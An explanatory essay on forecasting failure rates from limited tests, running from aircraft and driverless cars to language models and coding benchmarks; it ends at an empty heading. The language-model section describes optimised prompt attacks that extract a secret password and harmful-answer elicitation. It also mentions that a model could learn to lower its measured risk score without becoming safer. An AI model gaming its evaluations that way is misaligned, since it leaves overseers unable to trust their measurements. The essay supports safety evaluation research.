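NASA's X-43A was an uncrewed, 12-foot-long research aircraft with a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. To reach the scramjet's operating speed, it rode on the first stage of a Pegasus, a rocket that normally launches satellites. On 2 June 2001, a B-52 bomber released the first X-43A and its booster over the Pacific, and they went out of control within 14 seconds.

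The booster had a good record, but NASA released it from the B-52 at about 20,000 feet instead of the usual 40,000, so it passed through the speed of sound in denser air. According to the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), the dynamic pressure at Mach 1 was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus launch.

The sources explain the low launch differently. The board attributes the flight path to limits on the weight the B-52 could carry. Peebles, the project's historian, writes in his case study *Learning from Experience* that a normal launch would have taken the booster to Mach 10, when the test called for Mach 7. Engineers could have removed some of the propellant instead, but they considered that riskier.

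About 11.5 seconds after release, the vehicle began to roll from side to side 2.5 times a second. The control system responded too strongly, so the rolling grew. At 13 seconds the motor that moved the rudder stalled, and half a second later a fin broke off.

Before the flight, engineers had calculated a gain margin of 8 decibels in roll, meaning that the control system's response could have been about 2.5 times as strong before the vehicle became unstable. The requirement was 6 decibels, or a factor of 2. When investigators corrected the models, the margin fell below 2 decibels, or a factor of less than 1.26.

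Even the corrected models predicted a stable flight. The investigators reproduced the accident only when they included every correction and also varied the uncertain values. They had examined 613 possible faults and found that 11 had contributed. The model underestimated how much the fins and their motors flexed, used wind-tunnel data that had been entered incorrectly, and left out how the heat protection changed the vehicle's shape. The engineers had also tested too narrow a range of possible errors before the flight.

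Some of these faults were in models inherited from the Pegasus rocket. Its successful launches had presumably not exposed them because its usual flight path was gentler, with less than half the dynamic pressure of the new one. A good service record is evidence of how a system performs under the conditions that the record covers.

The wind-tunnel work had similar gaps. *The X-43 Fin Actuation System Problem* describes how engineers attached an X-43A shape to an existing Pegasus model whose fins moved in steps of five degrees, then interpolated between the steps. Peebles contrasts this with the work on the separation of the X-43A from its booster, which engineers studied with several wind tunnels, computer programs and a full-scale ground test. Separation was unfamiliar and looked dangerous, while the booster seemed proven.

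No intermediate flight tested the booster on its new path. A solid rocket cannot hold its speed while engineers study the data, so each step would have needed its own launch and booster. The project had planned an extra flight at Mach 5, but managers dropped it as costs rose. That flight might not have been a gentler test of the booster, because the rocket would have had even more surplus energy to lose.

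For the second launch, in March 2004, NASA removed propellant and returned to the normal release height. The X-43A reached Mach 6.83, and a third flight later that year reached Mach 9.68. Neither flight repeated the low path, so their success does not show that the corrected models would have worked there.

### When calculation can replace a flight

Flight tests are expensive, so manufacturers would like to skip some of them. Certification by analysis uses calculation or simulation instead of some or all flight tests to show that an aircraft meets a rule. The US Code of Federal Regulations already accepts either tests of the aircraft or "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing" as proof that it meets the rules on flight performance and handling.

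To show that a calculation is as accurate as a test, a manufacturer needs test results to compare it with. A company modifying an existing aircraft has results for at least the original design, but a company building a completely new aircraft has none.

Denham, Patil and colleagues, in *Framework for Estimating Performance and Associated Uncertainty for Modified Aircraft Configurations*, set out a simple way to use those results for a small change:

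forecast = calculation for the original + correction from its flight tests + calculated effect of the change

Suppose engineers calculate a drag of 250 counts for the original aircraft (one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001) and measure 262 in flight. The correction is 12 counts. If they calculate that a new equipment pod adds 8 counts, they add the correction to the new calculated total of 258 and forecast 270 counts for the modified aircraft.

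As with comparing two wings in a wind tunnel, this works only if the errors for the two versions are similar. Denham and colleagues also apply the original aircraft's uncertainty unchanged to the modified aircraft, which they consider suitable only for a small modification with well-understood effects. They do not specify how small the modification must be, and they tested their methods on simulated aircraft data.

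Regulators already accept some calculations of this kind. In *Approaches for Quantifying Uncertainties in Computational Modeling for Aerospace Applications*, Schaefer, Romero and colleagues give the example of a large antenna under a streamlined cover. A company may use a computer model of the airflow to show that the cover will not cause excessive vibration, provided the company understands the model's errors and shows that the model is valid for this purpose. Schaefer and colleagues regard such models as well tested at cruising conditions but more uncertain at the edge of the flight envelope, where a manufacturer usually most needs predictions.

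Sometimes a manufacturer has to rely on calculation for conditions it cannot test in flight. Olson (2018), in *Validation and Uncertainty Quantification of Doublet Lattice Flight Loads*, studied a Cessna business jet with new winglets that reduce the load on the wing in gusts. Engineers measured wing loads in flight and adjusted a computer model to match. The design also had to withstand loads well outside the range they had flown, which would have been impractical and unsafe to reach in flight. These included negative loads, which press the wing downwards and can damage the engines.

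Each flight manoeuvre produced thousands of readings, but Olson counted them as a single sample because they shared the same weather and loading. Counting each reading separately would have made the uncertainty look far too small.

The rule on flutter lets a manufacturer skip the flight test of a modification that has an insignificant effect on stability. But a change that looks minor can have a large effect. Garcia's list of changes that typically call for a flutter assessment includes mounting a camera on the fin and painting a control surface, which alters the surface's balance. A change to one part of the aircraft can also affect flutter in a distant part.

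The Boeing 747-8 was a new version of an aircraft that had been in service for decades. Yet the FAA's *Special Conditions* for the freighter describe a vibration that starts by itself and never completely dies out. The vibration did not grow without limit, but the FAA still classed it as an instability, and Boeing proposed using the outer ailerons to reduce it. Flight data from an original aircraft are therefore most useful when engineers can also show that the new design barely changes the important vibration modes and the airflow.

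### When to insist on a full-condition test

These cases suggest four grounds for refusing to rely on reduced tests and calculation alone:

- Behaviour could change abruptly between the tested conditions and the full ones, as it can with flutter or near the speed of sound.
- The prediction leaves out something that ground tests and calculations cannot reproduce. For this reason the FAA wants flight testers to check shock effects, buffet and control-surface buzz, a rapid vibration of surfaces such as the rudder.
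- Service will be harsher than any condition in which flight data have checked the model, even if the system has a good record in milder ones.
- The predicted margin is no larger than the errors that similar models have made. The X-43A's booster had 2 decibels more than it needed, and correcting the models took away over 6.

If a failure could kill someone or destroy the aircraft, any one of these is a strong reason to test. If a failure would only raise fuel consumption by 1%, a manufacturer might reasonably accept the risk and measure the result in service.

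Some full-condition tests are too dangerous to run, such as breaking an engine mount at dive speed to see whether the wing flutters. The FAA allows manufacturers to simulate such failures in flight at a lower maximum speed if they show, by comparing flight data with other tests or calculations, that the aircraft would be stable at higher speeds. Engineers can also test these failures on wind-tunnel models, where breaking a part doesn't put a crew at risk.

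A manufacturer can also lower the aircraft's limits to fit the evidence. The invented aircraft has a design dive speed of 450 knots, and the most cautious estimate of its flutter speed is 493 knots. If its makers accepted that estimate, they could keep the 15% margin by reducing the design dive speed to about 429 knots.

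## Working out how many trials a rare failure requires

Flight testers can approach flutter in steps because falling damping or converging frequencies usually show that it is near. A fault in a flight computer may give no such sign. If it doesn't appear during a test, the testers have little evidence except the number of trials.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in the next. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

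(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ n after n trials without a failure. For 100 trials, the bound is about 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%). If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 1 in 20. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, and two raise it to about 6.3 ÷ n.

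The rule also works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. If an aircraft completes the FAA's 300 hours of reliability flights without a serious failure, the flights show only that such failures probably occur less than once per 100 hours. Showing that they probably occur less than once per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without one. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to fly that long. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

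The trials must also be independent, and an hour of running software on the same inputs as the hour before is hardly a new trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines cases where assessors doubt that their trials are independent. Under some assumptions, a record that includes failures can eventually support more confidence in the software than one without failures. A plausible reason is that testers would also see a long run of successes if each trial mostly repeated the last.

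### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of arithmetic to computers that control aircraft and other dangerous systems. Their example allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. The table gives the expected wait for the first failure if testers run several copies at once.

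| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the test with reliability-growth models, which use the improvement after each repair to predict the software's reliability after the latest one. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. The failure rates roughly followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each repair cutting the rate to an average of about a quarter of its previous value.

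If the program handled ten inputs a second, it would be allowed to fail only about 3 times in 10¹⁵ inputs. According to the fitted line, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate. But they can't repair a bug until they have seen it, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line continues far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

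Testing faster than real time helps only in some cases. If software handled one input a month and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, it would need 16 days of testing. But a flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, and engineers often take longer to check each answer than the computer takes to produce it.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. At one input a second, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour, but engineers only have to test each version to a failure rate of one in a million inputs.

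The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. If they don't, the same individual failure rates could give an hourly chance of system failure anywhere from zero to about 1%. Programmers may well make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

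Further experiments could not confirm that versions of very reliable software fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would imply. A test lasting 100 years would have only about an 8% chance of revealing even one joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can disprove independence but can never show that it holds at the required level.

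The argument is convincing for tests that only count failures. Engineers may also have a mathematical proof that part of a program is correct, or good reasons to trust a simple design. Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot turn such evidence into a measured failure rate, though they don't deny its value.

### What a clean record implies about the future

Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a period without failures implies about the period that follows. They used a Bayesian calculation that began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of completing another s hours without one is

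t ÷ (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, a 99% chance of running another 10, and only about one chance in a million of running another billion. A failure-free record can support a forecast over a similar or shorter period, but not over one a thousand times longer.

An assessor who has good reason to trust the system can begin with a more favourable prior. Someone who is 90% sure before testing that the software contains no dangerous fault should expect at least a 90% chance that it will run for a billion hours without a dangerous failure. Almost all of that confidence comes from the prior, so the assessor needs to justify the 90%.

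*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. This prevents a convenient choice of prior from making the result too optimistic, but showing an extremely low failure rate still requires strong evidence from elsewhere.

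The same approach can guide the growth of a fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues calculate the likelihood that a fleet will run without failure over a limited future period. As the fleet operates longer without failure, the prediction improves and the operator can justify more driving.

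### How jetliners became so reliable

Jetliners seem to be an exception to these limits. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer infers from accident rates that their critical systems run for more than a billion hours between catastrophic failures. No manufacturer tests a new type of jetliner for nearly that long.

Downer argues that making failures rarer requires engineers to understand rarer conditions as well as test for more hours. To design a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand what could happen to it in 10,000 hours. For one that fails once in 100,000 hours, they must also understand conditions that are ten times rarer. Downer calls this progression the "march of nines", because reliability rises from 99.99% to 99.999% and so on. Each step makes it more likely that the tests omit something important. Even 3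 billion hours on a test stand would therefore leave a condition error of unknown size.

*Epistemological Chicken* (Downer 2009) describes Downer's best-known example, the bird-strike tests for new engines. Engineers ran an engine at full climbing power on an outdoor stand and fired a dead four-pound bird into it, or an eight-pound bird if the engine was very large. The engine was allowed to stop working, but not to catch fire, throw fragments through its casing or become impossible to shut down. Further tests used eight birds of one and a half pounds and sixteen of three ounces, and the engine had to keep at least three quarters of its power.

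The regulator specified the birds' weight but not their species, so testers often used chickens, which are cheap but which aircraft rarely hit in flight. Ducks and gulls of the same weight differ in shape and density, and engineers have found that small differences in density can change the damage. The birds also entered the engine one after another, unlike birds in a real flock. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, far more than the sixteen small birds in the test. No test used more than one large bird, although geese fly in flocks, and Canada geese forced US Airways Flight 1549 to land in the Hudson River in January 2009.

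Sometimes the false assumption is in the design itself. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Its designers had divided the metal skin into 10-inch squares with reinforcing straps between them. They expected a crack to open one square like a flap and release the cabin pressure harmlessly, and they allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. But salt water had got between the layers of metal, which corroded and cracked, and the straps did not stop the tear. Downer calls such events epistemic accidents, because they come from beliefs that were reasonable but wrong.

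Downer thinks two long-standing habits, rather than tests, explain the reliability of jetliners. The industry investigates accidents and near misses thoroughly and uses the results to correct its designs. It also changes designs slowly, often passing up new materials or layouts that could bring commercial advantages.

The rule of three helps explain why restraint in changing designs matters. Airliners worldwide fly tens of millions of hours a year, so even the whole fleet needs decades to accumulate the required 3 billion hours. A new type can draw on this record only if it resembles the earlier ones in the ways that affect safety, and every major change reduces the number of old hours that count as evidence for it.

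One good objection to this account is that engineers can examine an aircraft's design and parts as well as count its failures. They load a wing until it breaks to find out how much strength it has to spare. They also use physically separate backup systems, and Butler and Finelli accept that it is reasonable to assume electrically isolated hardware with its own power supply fails independently. Two units that each fail once in 100,000 hours would then both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This reasoning can justify claims of much greater reliability than testers could observe directly, though it does not cover a design fault that both units share.

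The bird-strike case is also weaker than it first appears. Downer concedes that airliner engines routinely take in birds without trouble, so the tests evidently represent ordinary strikes fairly well. Regulators knew that the tests omitted flocks of geese, and Downer accepts that no practical engine could always survive one. The 1988 fuselage failure is therefore a much better example of a hidden risk than Flight 1549, which involved a risk that regulators had knowingly accepted.

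New designs could test Downer's explanation. Boeing's 787 entered service in 2011 with a fuselage made largely of carbon fibre instead of aluminium, and it had no fatal crash until 2025. That record suggests that analysis and testing can support a large change, but it is too short to show whether Downer is right. According to Boeing, the fleet had flown only about 30 million hours before that crash, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of one fatal crash per 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the rate Downer set out to explain.

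Downer has good reason to say that tests alone cannot demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. It is harder to say how much of airliners' actual reliability came from service experience and how much from good analysis, because manufacturers used both throughout. The safety record also depends on the organisation that produced it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because workers had not fitted its bolts. Downer regards this as an ordinary, avoidable error and a sign that Boeing may be losing the habits that produced its safety record.

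The argument matters most for technologies that have no comparable history. According to a summary from its distributor, Penguin Random House, Downer's book *Rational Accidents* concludes that aviation's methods are much harder to transfer to other fields than people assume. For example, there are far fewer nuclear reactors than airliners, so there are fewer failures to learn from.

### Driverless cars

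Driverless cars have a less extreme target, because human drivers crash fairly often. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the distance that cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse:

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

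Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into use.

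*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had by 2020 driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion. Even if no one had died in 20 million miles of driving, the upper bound on the death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the rate for human drivers. The simulated miles could reveal only the hazards that the simulator reproduced.

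Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's distance, which applies only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where one driver was blameless. If this death is counted, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

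Injuries give a much clearer result because they are more common. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If those drivers had 3 injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 810 over the distance Waymo's cars drove, compared with about 146 for Waymo. Allowing for chance, the reduction would then be between about 79% and 85%, so sampling error is no longer the main concern.

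The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more. In a method published in 2025, Waymo's researchers take human crash rates from police records for the areas where the cars operate, raise them to allow for unreported crashes, and weight them towards the places where Waymo drives most. Each step requires an estimate, and the company is assessing its own product. Still, if the adjusted human rate were 30% too high, the reduction would fall only from 82% to about 77%. The human rate would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear.

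This is strong evidence that the cars are involved in fewer injuries on the roads they have mostly used. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which may have different causes, and about unfamiliar conditions. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

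How much experience in one setting should count in another depends on how similar the settings are. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor starts with 80% confidence that a car is safe enough. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting raises it only to about 90%, even though the earlier setting was harder. More scenarios from the earlier setting would add very little, because the result also depends on what the assessor believed at the start.

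### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers can test a language model on far more inputs than they can a car or an aircraft, but users may send the model billions. Deployment simulation, like any method that counts failures, cannot measure failures too rare to appear in its sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to address this by measuring how close the model came to failing.

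A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A prompt that produces a refusal in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Estimating this probability makes a test without failures more informative, much as flight testers can measure damping to learn about flutter before it occurs.

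They then looked at how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases. First they converted each probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to rarer prompts.

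Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the scores lie on a straight line, it falls by a quarter of its current value each time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

| Rarity of prompt | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
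| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

In the main experiment, another model wrote up to 100,000 prompts requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from as few as 100 prompts and checked them against as many as 90,000. To save time, they usually measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer.

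The straight-line forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases.

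A smaller experiment sampled full answers and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, so their results, though useful, don't cover what happens when real users ask different things. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would also span six orders of magnitude, and they tested a range of three.

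In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated each prompt's risk of producing a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling needs. They altered a model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for how much less likely the original model was to give each answer. Their estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts predicted the highest risk among the other 70% well.

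That is an easier test than a long extrapolation, since the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. The prompts were also rewordings of 309 questions, and Angell and colleagues divided the prompts at random, so most questions probably appeared in both groups. The rewordings had large effects. For one question, a mild change in wording raised a model's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

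A more direct test gave a worse result. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the straight-line method to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the highest probability among 2,050 further prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250.

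According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the method assumes that the highest scores continue along the same line and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will produce the highest scores in use. They found that even when both assumptions hold, the standard way of fitting the line tends to make the forecast slightly too high. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Developers can't treat that tendency as a safety margin, because leaving out one of those kinds of prompt pushes the forecast down.

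They demonstrated this with a model instructed to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary prompts was almost no use for predicting how the model would respond to the attacks.

To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model to make the same forecasting method work better on it. This cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in the password test, and a gentler version of the training cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, and a model could learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer. They therefore also checked longer answers that the training had not scored, and found no leaked passwords.

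Other researchers search for rare failures and then estimate how often they would occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) did this with 12 models for answers that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimated frequency still depends on which prompts the researchers use to represent normal use.

The rule of three still gives a limit on how common a kind of prompt is when it never appears in the sample. If a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from real use and none is of that kind, such prompts could make up to about 0.3% of use, or 3 million in every billion. The straight-line fit gives no limit on how badly the model will respond to them, but a developer who can think of the missing kind can write examples and test the model on them.

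## Predicting how well an AI model will do real work

A company choosing an AI model for its programmers usually cares more about how much useful work the model will help them do than about very rare failures. Forecasting begins before the model exists, when its developer estimates its ability from the results of smaller models. After training, testers measure the model with prompts, tools and budgets that may differ from the customer's. The customer then has to judge what the score means for people doing a job.

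### From small training runs to a large one

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln p. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%.

Loss falls smoothly as developers put more computing into training. A scaling law describes this with a formula such as

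loss = c + a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computing and developers fit a, b and c to a series of small runs. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing they used, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose a and c are both 1.5, b is 0.1, and C counts multiples of the computing used in the smallest run. The loss is then 3.00 for the smallest run, 2.45 with 100 times as much computing, 2.10 with 10,000 times and 1.88 with a million times. A developer can fit the curve to the three smaller runs and forecast the loss of the largest before paying for it.

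OpenAI used small training runs to forecast the final loss of GPT-4, which it released in 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), those runs used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the forecast was very accurate.

Customers don't buy low loss, however, and success at a task can change much more abruptly. Consider a task with 20 steps, all of which the model must get right:

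| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task | −ln of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 36% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

A tester who gave the weakest model 50 of these tasks would probably see at most one success, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability. The values in the last column change more gradually at the low end, so they are easier to extrapolate.

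OpenAI used the logarithm of the pass rate to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method works only on problems that even the small models sometimes solve, so it could not forecast abilities that they lacked entirely. On another task, accuracy had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

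Later work suggests that GPT-4's programming forecast was a fairly favourable case. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They looked for a relation of the form

task score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

with new constants for each task. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

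Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers run the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose smoothly in one study but went up and down in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but a clearer one in a study with a wider range of losses. The figure of 39% therefore applies more to the experiments behind it than to language models in general. A developer who wants to extrapolate a task score still has to check first that the score changes predictably in their own set-up.

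*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have matching abilities if they learned from the same data, even when they differ in size, design or the way they split text into pieces. This helps with prediction, but developers usually change the data from one generation to the next, and models with the same loss may then have different abilities.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the records of many past training runs. The network uses a new model's scores so far, along with detailed losses, to forecast its later scores. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The forecast relies on measurements of the system itself, as a flight tester's does when plotting damping, so the developer has to begin the expensive training run to obtain them.

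All these methods work best for the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further on particular kinds of tasks and connect it to tools, so its final ability also depends on choices the small runs did not include.

### How prompts, tools and budgets change a score

The measured ability of a finished model can depend on how it is tested. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022), an early OpenAI model solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic problems without an instruction to think step by step, and 78.7% with it. Current models reason before answering without this instruction, so adding it would improve their scores much less.

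A model's performance can depend on the tools it is given. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on a set of real software problems. The model solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands for searching and editing files that the researchers had designed for language models.

The computing budget is harder to standardise because a user can always buy more attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 250. Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each problem in the set used for SWE-agent. It solved 56% of them at least once, compared with 15.9% on a single attempt.

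Which figure is the better forecast depends on how the programmer checks the answers. A programmer with a reliable automatic check can discard 249 bad answers and keep the good one, so the single-attempt score understates what they can achieve. A programmer who has to read every answer will get a result much closer to the single-attempt score of 15.9% than to the 250-attempt score.

Faults in the test also raise and lower scores. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model receives the code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch. It succeeds if the patched code passes automated tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. If all of those were impossible to solve, even a perfect model would score only 90% to 95%, and a small difference between two models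 near that limit would mean little.

A common fault is that a test is too strict. OpenAI explains that programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, so a model can fail even if it solves the problem in another valid way.

How testers should set up a model depends on what the score is for. To forecast ordinary use, they should use the set-up customers will have, including their spending limits. To find the most a model can do, they should improve the prompts and tools and raise the budget until the score stops rising. Even then, somebody may later find a better set-up.

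### When maintainers judge the code

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts the outcome people care about. It depends on the outcome as well as the test, so a benchmark may be good at predicting whether code will be accepted but poor at predicting how much time it saves. Scores can be much too high and still have good predictive validity if they are too high by about the same amount for every model. Users can then subtract the excess, as an aircraft maker could correct drag predictions that were always 5% too low.

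METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this difference for SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On this scale, the automated scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests.

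The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was untidy or ignored the project's standards. The automated tests rarely failed an acceptable patch. In a check of 27 problems where a patch had failed the tests, the maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one.

This comparison isolates the effect of scoring unusually well, because the model, the task and the patch stayed the same and only the judge changed. The gap between automated test results and maintainers' acceptance also varied somewhat between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many more patches passed the automated tests, but most of the additional ones failed on code quality, so the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly moved. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Claude models. A buyer comparing only benchmark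 scores would have missed both facts.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected patch. METR therefore treats the result as a warning against reading scores too literally, and does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable code. Better prompts might have prevented many of the complaints about style.

Newer models pass far more tests, but high scores still don't guarantee acceptable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

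### Medical advice for the public

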